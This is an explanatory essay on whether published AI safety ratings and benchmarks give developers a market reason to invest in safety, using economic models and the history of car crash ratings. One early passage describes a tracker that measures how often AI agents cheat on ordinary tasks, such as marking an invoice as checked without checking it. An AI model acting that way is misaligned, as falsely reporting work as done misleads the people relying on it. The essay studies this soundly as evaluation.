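# Public safety ratings and benchmarks as market incentives for AI developers

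## What is a public safety rating of an AI system or developer?

A public safety rating is a published score or grade that lets outsiders compare the safety of products or companies. Governments, non-profits and private companies have long published such ratings for cars, restaurants and hospitals. Ratings of AI models and their developers are only a few years old. They are appealing partly because they can give a company a financial reason to spend on safety even where no law requires it, if good scores win customers and bad scores drive them away. Evidence is needed to determine whether AI companies respond this way.

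Each new car at a dealership in the United States has a safety rating of one to five stars on its window. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs frontal and side crash tests, measures how easily the car rolls over, and combines the results into one score for the risk of injury to the people inside. A buyer choosing between two small hatchbacks, one with five stars and one with three, can see which protects its occupants better and weigh that against the price. The stars are comparable only among vehicles of similar size and weight, so a buyer can't use them to compare a hatchback with a pickup truck.

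Suppose a firm wants an AI model to process its invoices as an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The firm worries that the agent will cheat, for instance by marking an invoice as checked without checking it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes a figure for roughly this risk in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If the invoices resembled the scenarios, the firm could expect cheating in about 8 of every 1,000 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 80 with Gemini 4 Neon. But the invoices may well differ from the scenarios, and the firm cannot easily check, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out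 of training data.

Both the stars and Gray Swan's percentages come from product tests, in which a rater runs the same tests on each product. A company scorecard instead rates a firm's policies and conduct, which experts usually judge from documents. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of experts grade AI companies from A to F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The two kinds of rating can differ for the same firm, because a company with careful procedures may still release a model that cheats.

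A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers apply to every system in the same way. *HELM Safety* (2024), from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, is a benchmark for language models. A benchmark is an instrument, like the barrier and the dummy in a crash test. It produces a rating only when somebody runs it on several models and publishes the scores side by side, which often doesn't happen. CRFM cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and observed that no mechanism ensured that anyone would run them on the major models. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether any developer had adopted it. Five interviews are a small sample, but the complaint fits what CRFM described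 two years earlier.

### Who rates, with whose consent, and what they publish

Rating schemes differ in three choices that affect how much pressure they can put on a maker.

Ratings differ in who issues them. American car buyers can consult two raters, according to AARP's *What Do Vehicle Safety Ratings Actually Mean?*: NHTSA, which is part of the government, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit. AI has government institutes, non-profits and university groups too, as well as commercial testing firms, which need revenue. One of the main questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin's review of the economics of ratings, is whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. The same question applies to AI raters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 (a product test, although its name resembles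 that of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard). According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), industry partners identified the harms that the index covers first. The firm drew up the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Nvidia trains its own models. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but it does mean that companies with a stake in the results helped decide which harms were worth testing.

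Another choice is whether to require the maker's consent. US government testers don't need it for cars because they buy them from ordinary dealerships, according to NADA, the American car dealers' trade association. Testers don't need it for open-weight models either, since anyone can download the parameters. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, but testers can pay for access like any other customer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models on local machines without safety filters. Closed models may have their developers' filters switched on, which may explain part of any gap in results between the two types.

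The developer's consent matters more when a rater wants to examine something a paying customer cannot reach, such as an unreleased model, a closed model with its filters off, or records of how the company's own staff use it. In these cases, the rater sees only what the developer agrees to show. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether meaningful oversight will come from the way Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allows independent evaluations.

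Raters also differ in how much they publish. In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute published test results without naming the models, so no buyer could act on them. Near the other extreme, NHTSA publishes its test procedures and reports along with its star ratings. AI raters tend to fall between the two. Gray Swan publishes all its results with the models named but withholds the questions, because developers could otherwise train on them. The Future of Life Institute publishes the average of its experts' grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

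### The chain from score to safety

Some raters want to change companies as well as inform their customers. The Stanford-based team that compiles *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard of how open AI companies are about their work, counts it among the "mechanisms used to shape AI companies" as well as among measuring instruments. For a score to make AI safer by way of the market, five things have to happen in order:

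1. Someone publishes a score.
2. Someone with leverage over the developer (the firm that trains the model) reacts to it.
3. The developer expects to gain or lose by that reaction.
4. The developer spends more on safety.
5. The system becomes safer.

The idea has a precedent in the "action cycle" that the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described for public disclosure in general. In *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of their 2007 book, the cycle begins when the people who use information perceive and understand it. *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief by Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), lists the conditions under which disclosure tends to work, and several of them correspond to links in the chain.

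Several groups might react to a safety rating. Buyers have the most obvious leverage because they can switch to another developer. Many buyers are companies that build products on another company's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This harms the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to check safety scores before choosing a model. Rival developers can advertise a better score or copy the practices that earned it. Investors may see a low score as a warning of lawsuits, and staff may prefer to work for a company with a high one. Governments can react both as large customers and as lawmakers. One of the benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed suggested using benchmarks to implement government regulation, and Fung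 and colleagues note that firms sometimes improve their disclosure to avoid stricter rules.

The chain can fail at any step. For example, people with leverage may not use a published score. Fung and colleagues think the most important condition is that new information becomes part of the routines people already use to make decisions. The stars on a car window meet this condition because buyers see them when they look at the car. In September 2026, before Artificial Analysis had a safety index, the model recommendation tool on its main comparison page let users prioritize intelligence, speed and cost, but not safety. Another of Li and colleagues' interviewees saw no clear difference in consequences between a good and a bad score on a safety benchmark.

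Buyers may also have little reason to care about an AI safety rating. NHTSA's star ratings for cars describe the danger to the people inside the car, who are usually the buyer and the buyer's family. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a person without consent, which harm someone who was never a customer.

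Even when buyers react to a safety rating, the developer has to notice and understand why. A developer that loses a client may never learn whether the client left over the safety score, the price or the speed. Fung and colleagues warn that disclosure fails when companies cannot distinguish changes in customers' choices, and the reasons for them, from noise.

The developer must then be able to do something about it. AI may have an advantage over cars here, because car designers are often locked into cycles of two to three years, as Fung and colleagues point out. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A developer that releases models at that rate can correct a fault quickly if it wants to, though it may decide that issuing a press release costs less.

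The last link holds only to the extent that the score measures safety. Otherwise, a developer can spend money on raising its score without making the system safer. Fung and colleagues think disclosure is unlikely to work when people disagree about how to measure improvement, and they give school performance as an example. Safety is similarly hard to define. A researcher who built a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

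Strong evidence for one link is only weak evidence for the whole chain, because every link has to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that once a score is published, each of the four remaining links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain would then hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This is a reason to be wary of inferring that ratings improve safety from evidence that buyers read them.

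Ratings can also help people outside this chain. A driver who picks a five-star car is safer even if no car maker changes anything, and a firm that switches to a model that cheats less gets fewer bad runs. An engineer may also fix a flaw just because a test revealed it. These benefits are not evidence that ratings create a market incentive to invest.

### What counts as safety investment

An AI developer can spend on safety in several ways, and only some of them look like spending.

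Training is the most direct. The developer collects or generates examples of good and bad conduct and trains the model on them, so that it declines to help with a crime or stops giving medical advice that it is not fit to give. Tsoy's model of the market measures safety investment by the number of such examples. In it, a firm that builds on the model has a cost per unit of output of

a + b / n^β

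where n is the effective number of safety-training examples, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the cost that more training could remove, and β reflects how easily the model learns. If β were one half, four times as many examples would halve the removable part, and sixteen times as many would cut it to a quarter. Early spending therefore buys more safety than later spending. The formula is for common, lower-impact errors such as toxic replies, and Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out.

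Safeguards are programs separate from the model. A typical one, a classifier, checks each request or reply and blocks the dangerous ones. Testing means paying people to attack the model before criminals do, and giving outside experts the time and access to look for faults. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes to participants in its public attack competitions, which gives some idea of the price of modest-scale testing. After release, staff and software monitor for misuse and cut off the accounts responsible. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting on malicious uses it has disrupted.

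A developer that holds back a finished model for another month of testing loses money mainly through lost sales. It also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. These losses would not appear in a budget, but for a company in a close race, delay could well be the most expensive safety measure.

Outsiders can see little of a developer's safety work. The same engineers, data and training runs may serve both safety and usefulness, so spending on the two would be hard to separate even in honest accounts. Companies run their own safety evaluations but rarely share the tools or open them to outside scrutiny. Industry participants interviewed by Li and colleagues described these evaluations as a mixture of deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback. Many harms are diffuse or slow to appear, so a developer that skimped on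 safety may look the same for months as one that did not.

Outsiders can still see how the released model behaves, which product tests measure, and what the company publishes about itself. Several large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when they appear. Companies can change these frameworks without notice, and *Silent Revision* (2026) examines such undisclosed changes. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation warranted. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice, which is awkward for an index that relies heavily on published material and companies' survey answers.

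## Why would a published score make a firm spend more on safety?

The economic case for publishing quality scores starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars. The paper describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, so owners of good cars tend to keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

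In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so the sale of any car could benefit both of them. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars sell. If buyers could see the quality of each car and had enough money, every car would sell.

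Akerlof's car owners can't change the quality of their cars, whereas an AI developer can decide how safe to make a model. But Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge goods by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. Suppose that ten developers sell equal numbers of subscriptions, and that customers would pay $100 a year more for a model they knew to be safe. One developer makes its model safe, at a cost of $30 per subscription. If customers learn that one model in ten is now safe but not which one, they will pay $10 more for any of them. The developer with the safe model loses $20 per subscription, while its nine rivals each gain $10 per subscription without making their models safer. If a credible score shows which model is safe, its developer can charge the full $100 extra and keep $70 of it.

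Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. A safety rating is a graded certificate, and it works only if people trust the issuer. Akerlof noted that a diploma likewise helps a student less when employers consider the school unreliable. In theory, careful sellers could also publish the evidence themselves, and buyers would assume the worst about sellers who didn't, which economists call unraveling.

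Unlike used-car sellers, AI developers have well-known brands. Akerlof observed that a brand lets customers retaliate, since they can stop buying it. This threat should already discourage faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers to routine questions. It is much weaker for faults that appear rarely, or only after a year, so a published score could help most with those.

An experiment with AI systems supports the buyers' half of the argument. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants hand over decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten. The number of bad systems varied between pools. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones, but showing the quality of its data did not. The effect of showing accuracy was large enough to offset a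 doubling of the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems made up most of the pool. Even participants who saw both measures were too cautious, handing over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and the researchers set the quality of the systems, so it doesn't show whether makers would have improved them.

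### What one grade is worth

Whether a maker improves its product depends on what a better grade would earn. Take an invented developer whose sales bring in $4 billion a year after the direct costs of serving customers. Suppose that 10% of this business comes from buyers who consult a safety rating, and that a rise of one grade wins or keeps 5% of those buyers' business. The grade is then worth

$4 billion × 10% × 5% = $20 million a year.

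A safety measure that raises the grade pays for itself if it costs $15 million a year, but not if it costs $100 million, however much safer it makes the model. The $100 million measure would pay for itself only if half of the firm's business came from buyers who consult the rating, or if the grade swayed a quarter of the buyers who already consult it.

The calculation changes when a rival can respond. Suppose two developers of the same size can each buy the $15 million measure, and any customers one gains come from the other. The table shows the yearly result for one developer, compared with a market in which neither improves.

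| | Rival does nothing | Rival improves too |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does nothing | 0 | −$20 million |
| Developer improves | +$5 million | −$15 million |

The developer is $5 million better off if it improves, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both improve. Their grades are then equal again, customers have no reason to move, and each developer is $15 million a year worse off than when it started. But both now sell safer models, and the gain in safety lasts because a developer that stopped paying for it would lose $20 million of business.

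This depends on one developer raising its safety spending first. A developer that expects its rival to copy it within weeks is choosing between a market where neither spends more and one where both pay $15 million. It may prefer the former, and two developers who understand each other well could both hold back without ever discussing it. That would be harder with six developers than with two, or if one were a newcomer with few customers to lose.

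### Harm that stays out of the accounts

These sums leave out harm to people outside the sale. Suppose the $100 million measure would also prevent fraud that costs such people $500 million a year. Society would be much better off with the measure, but the developer would still be paying $100 million for a grade worth $20 million to it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical market failure in which a company's development costs do not include all the harm its product does to society. If victims could sue successfully, the developer would have to pay for that harm in damages. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing law can make AI developers pay in this way. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private. The developer, the firm that built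 the application, the firm that deployed it and the user also share responsibility.

A rater can include harm to third parties in a score, but this will affect sales only if buyers care about that harm. A travel agency has good reason to avoid a chatbot that misleads its customers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help fraudsters, who are unlikely to work through a travel agency's chatbot. A government buying on behalf of the public might pay for that, as might a company that fears being associated with a scandal. Without such buyers, a rating mostly encourages developers to prevent the harms their customers care about.

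### A developer and its business customers

The $20 million above rests on an assumption about how strongly customers react. Tsoy works out what safety is worth to business customers from the way they compete with each other. In this model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing client firms. They act in the following order:

1. The provider chooses how many safety-training examples to pay for.
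2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client decides how many examples of its own to add.
4. The clients choose how much to produce and compete for consumers.

Each client's cost per unit of output follows the formula given earlier, a + b / n^β, in which more safety training lowers the cost of accidents. The effective number of training examples, n, combines the work of both parties:

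n = k + (p + 1)^ρ

The client supplies k examples and the provider supplies p. The 1 stands for the model's safety before any extra training. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general examples carry over to the client's own tasks. If ρ is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider have about the same effect as 100 from the client.

Clients in this model tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A client that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can produce more and take sales from its competitors, which is a gain for the client but only a transfer within the industry. With five clients whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a given cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the client as to the industry under Tsoy's formulas. If β is one half, each client then aims for about 76% more effective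 examples than would be best for joint profits, though the public may benefit from the extra safety. The developers in the table above are in a similar position. Adding more competitors doesn't keep raising safety, because it also cuts each client's profits and therefore how much is worth spending on safety.

Tsoy concludes that the provider may, but won't necessarily, spend too little on safety. In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the clients pay for accidents, so the provider earns money from safety only by charging higher fees. It spends the money before bargaining over those fees, and the bargaining leaves part of the added value with the clients. The clients might collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates alone. However, one batch of training examples serves every client, so the provider's return grows with the number of clients.

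Making the provider legally responsible wouldn't necessarily make it spend more on safety. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through fees and its safety investment stays the same.

In the model, clients know how safe the provider's AI is when they bargain over the fee. In reality they often don't, and without that knowledge a careful provider could charge no more than a careless one, as in Akerlof's market. A rating could supply the knowledge and so let a careful developer charge more, even if few customers switched.

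The other, less encouraging feature is that each client has a target for the effective number of examples and adds only enough of its own to reach it. If the provider does more, the clients do less, and the total stays the same until the provider alone exceeds the target. A provider could therefore earn a better grade without making the products people use any safer.

None of this extends to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes. A travel agency can learn from experience what a hundred bad replies cost it, but it has no such experience of a disaster, and most of the harm from one would fall on other people.

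### When rivals read the scores

Published scores also inform competitors, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry about that. In its model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes a measure of enmity, e, and when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

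With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own;
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability;
- 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve its odds slightly but add risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway, so at these values the cut isn't worthwhile. Once both capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the other team is. If the gap is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, because at any higher level the follower could overtake by cutting its own safety further and still have some chance of success. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could win with full precautions.

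Even in this model, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that revealing rivals' capabilities raises risk in some ways and lowers it in others. For example, states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

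The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, with a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm that speeds past the safe pace can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Publishing capabilities would therefore help. The 2026 model seems more realistic than the 2013 one for companies that release several AI systems a year, though less so if one breakthrough could settle the race.

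*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which added to the risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, although this result was statistically weaker. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed. If developers behave similarly, published safety scores could lead firms to copy their rivals, whether those rivals are taking care or cutting corners.

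For ordinary commercial models, raters should probably still publish capability scores beside safety scores. Developers already know roughly where they stand from public rankings, so adding a safety column reveals little more. Buyers also need both scores, since a model that refuses every request would be safe but useless.

The concern is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems, because the results also reveal how capable a model is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of such a danger. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if rivals speed up.

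If a laboratory gains nothing from publishing warnings except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce overall risk, even after its rival responds. Ding shows that outside rewards remove this guarantee, though a limited reward can still reduce risk when the laboratory has little to lose in an accident. A scorecard that gives marks for publishing dangerous findings would be an outside reward. Raters could limit the harm by reporting such findings in broad bands, or by sending the details privately to those who need them for defence. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to accelerate after each public warning.

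### What the argument needs

A score can make a developer spend more on safety only if buyers can see a difference between developers. If the leading developers all score between 97 and 98 out of 100, a better score might sway 0.5% of the buyers who consult the rating instead of 5%. The grade in the earlier example would then be worth $2 million, less than the $15 million the safety measure costs. The same happens if the differences are large but only 1% of the business, rather than 10%, comes from buyers who consult the rating.

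The improvement must also earn the developer more than it costs, and each further improvement tends to cost more, because early safety training achieves more than later training. In Tsoy's formula with β at one half, if a developer had to spend $15 million to halve the reducible cost of accidents, it would have to spend another $60 million to halve it again. A developer that could earn $20 million from each halving would stop after the first.

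Finally, the score must be valid, meaning that a model can't get a better one without being safer. Suppose a developer could get the same grade as the $15 million improvement would earn by spending $2 million to train its model on questions that resemble the test. Buyers who saw only the grade would reward both equally, so the developer would save $13 million by training for the test.

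## Did published ratings make cars, restaurants and hospitals safer?

Ratings have changed how manufacturers build cars, and drivers of better-rated cars are less likely to die in a crash. The evidence for restaurants and hospitals is weaker. A reanalysis of the data did not support a famous finding that restaurant grades improved safety, and report cards on heart surgeons may have harmed some of the sickest patients.

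### How cars get their grades

NHTSA has crashed new cars and published the results since 1978. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the agency picks models it expects to sell well and models with a new structure or new safety equipment. Contractors crash the basic version of each model. At the time of the review, the frontal and side tests copied the legally required ones but ran 5 mph faster, to reveal differences between cars that all met the legal minimum. The government pays for the whole programme. In 2004 its budget was $7.7 million for 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests, or about $64,000 a test. About 85% of new vehicles sold that year had a crash rating.

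NHTSA originally published raw injury measurements. It switched to star ratings in the 1990s, after Congress asked for something clearer, but buyers still had to look them up. Congress later ordered carmakers to print the stars on the price sticker in each new car's window. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2006) applied this requirement to cars built from 1 September 2007, and required the sticker on an unrated car to say that the government had not rated it. In later consumer research for NHTSA, most people did not realize that the ratings were on the sticker.

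The other American rater, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gets its money from car insurers, who pay out less when crashes injure fewer people. It mostly tests models with a large market share, though makers can nominate others, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the institute buys its cars from dealers, and a maker who asks for an extra test must reimburse it for the car. Engineers measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the cabin and read the sensors in the dummy. They also put greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees to see what those parts hit. The institute then grades the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. For some tests it will grade a car from the maker's own data and video, with occasional audits, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017).

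Euro NCAP, the European programme, belongs to a group of governments, motoring clubs and consumer organizations. Any member can nominate a car, as can its maker, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Makers often pay for their own ratings, which looks like a conflict of interest. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) contains several rules to limit it. Euro NCAP tests the same version of a car regardless of who pays. A sponsor can normally choose the laboratory, but no brand can use the same one more than three times in a row. If testers find a prototype part in a car, they repeat the test. For the maker's next two models, they then take cars from places such as dealers' stock, at least a month after customers get theirs. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*.

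### A test that most cars failed

IIHS began its crash tests in 1995 by driving cars at 40 mph into a barrier that overlapped 40% of the front. Most early models did badly. By 2012 nearly every car had been earning a good grade for years, but drivers of these cars were still being killed or seriously injured in frontal crashes. In about a quarter of those crashes, only the outer edge of the front had hit something, such as a tree or the corner of another car. The parts designed to crumple and absorb energy are mostly in the middle half of the front, so a blow at the edge misses them and can drive the front wheel back into the space around the driver's feet.

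In 2012 the institute added the small overlap test, in which 25% of the vehicle's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. About 10% of the first vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. By 2023 almost every vehicle the institute tested was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

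In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) examined whether vehicles with better ratings in this test also protected drivers better on the road. They used frontal crashes that American police recorded between 2012 and 2020, and calculated the share of drivers in these crashes who died for each rating. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, but the 5% difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

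The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Without these adjustments, the grades could look more useful than they were. For example, heavy vehicles protect their occupants better, so if they also earned better grades, some of the effect of weight would be mistaken for a difference that the grades had measured.

Other explanations remain. Vehicles with good grades tend to be newer designs, which may also have better airbags, or automatic brakes that reduce the speed of a crash. Cautious people may choose well-rated cars and also drive more slowly or wear seat belts more often. None of the adjustments directly accounts for these possibilities. Both researchers also worked for IIHS, so the institute was in effect evaluating its own programme, although the crash records are public.

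The benefit in small overlap crashes alone is probably larger than 12%. American crash records don't show which part of the front was hit, so the study had to count all frontal crashes, including many that the test does not imitate. However, cars rated acceptable already showed almost all of the measured benefit, so improving from acceptable to good may have saved few lives.

Other crash tests show bigger differences. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the institute's original side test, which began in 2003, were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. This difference is plausible because many of the poor-rated vehicles had no side airbags. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in vehicles that did well in the 1995 test, but not in every group of vehicles.

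### The passenger's side

These studies compare well-rated cars with badly rated ones. They don't show that the ratings caused makers to build better cars, since makers might have improved them anyway as materials got cheaper or engineers learned more. The best evidence on that question came from a discovery about the front passenger seat.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The wreckage pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4's two sides had different structures. The Subaru Forester looked the same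 on both sides but still did much worse on the passenger's side.

The passenger's side works almost like the control group in an experiment. It was part of the same car, and the main difference was that nobody graded it. Cheaper steel or better engineering would have helped both sides, so a strong driver's side and a weak passenger's side suggest that carmakers made many of the improvements because of the test.

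Some of the gap has innocent causes. The institute had chosen cars that did well on the driver's side, so a few would have done slightly worse on the other side by chance. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side. These causes could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V, but not the 13-inch difference in the RAV4.

The engineers also ran the older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run that test on cars with the driver on the right, so a carmaker that sells the same design around the world has to make both sides strong. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left.

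David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, so they were not simply cheating. Every car on the road has a driver but often no front passenger. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and four years after the test began, buyers had no way to know that a good grade might cover only the driver's seat.

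The institute started grading the passenger's side in 2017. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars were rated good and none had a seriously weak structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," said Becky Mueller, the engineer who had led the 2016 study. Midsize cars may already have been better than small SUVs, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Some makers were slower. Toyota had strengthened the driver's side of its Sienna minivan in 2015 but not the passenger's, and the Sienna came last of three minivans in 2018, as The Drive's *The 2018 Toyota Sienna Comes up Short in IIHS Crash Testing* reported. The redesigned 2019 RAV4 was rated good on both sides, according to Autoblog (2019). By 2023, virtually every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides.

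### When every car gets top marks

A rating that succeeds in raising scores tends to become less useful as most products approach the top. By 2004, cars in NHTSA's frontal test averaged 4.6 stars out of 5 for the driver, and over 95% of that year's crash tests ended in four or five stars. GAO concluded that the programme gave makers little reason to improve further and buyers little help in choosing a car.

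A car could also earn a high rating despite serious weaknesses. In its side crash tests, NHTSA hit cars with a low barrier about the size of an ordinary car and left injuries to the dummy's head out of its star ratings. IIHS used a taller barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV, and counted head injuries. NHTSA had given four or five stars to 21 of the 27 vehicles that IIHS rated poor.

Raters can respond by making the test harder. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years. IIHS has retired its original frontal, side and roof tests (IIHS, 2025) and replaced the side test with one that delivers 82% more energy. It also added a back-seat dummy to the 40% frontal test, because makers had improved protection in the front and neglected the back. In the first results of its new test for neck injuries, published in January 2026, IIHS rated only 4 of 18 small SUVs good (IIHS, *News releases*).

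Toughening a crash test doesn't help people whose safety no test measures. Ratings at the time measured how well a vehicle protected its own occupants, not the harm it did to anyone else. A heavy vehicle has more energy to absorb when it hits a fixed barrier, so makers built large vehicles with stiffer fronts. Some experts told GAO that this had made them more dangerous to smaller cars. In frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van, almost four times as many people died in the car as in the other vehicle.

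### Did buyers react?

Ratings can work through the market only if buyers prefer cars with better grades, or makers expect them to. There is little evidence on actual sales. After the small overlap crash test results for small SUVs came out in May 2013, researchers surveyed Subaru and Jeep dealers. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers reported that sales of the Subaru Forester, which was rated good, rose by 14%. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell by 2%.

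The institute's president summed this up as "Safety sells", but sales of all Subarus rose by 11% over the same period. If Forester sales would have risen at that rate anyway, the grade accounts for only about 3 percentage points of their growth. The institute suggests that a good result for one model helps the whole brand, which would make the true effect larger. The survey relied on dealers' reports and can't be used to decide between these explanations. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* describes sales of the Jeep Patriot as unchanged, so a poor grade seems to have had little effect on its sales. The Forester that buyers chose was later found to give only marginal protection to the front passenger.

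Other evidence points the other way. When the American television programme *Dateline* broadcast IIHS crash tests, neither market shares nor share prices moved measurably.

Makers may still have had an incentive to improve. If they all took the threat of losing buyers seriously and made safer cars, we would expect flat sales, as in the earlier example of two AI developers. Makers told GAO that crash results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five stars. They may also have overestimated how much buyers cared, in which case the ratings worked partly because of that mistake.

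Carmakers ignored at least one set of tests. IIHS used to crash cars at low speed to see how well their bumpers prevented damage. Buyers hardly reacted to the results, and carmakers did little to improve them, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*. This suggests that carmakers respond to buyers, and that a published score alone is not enough to make them improve.

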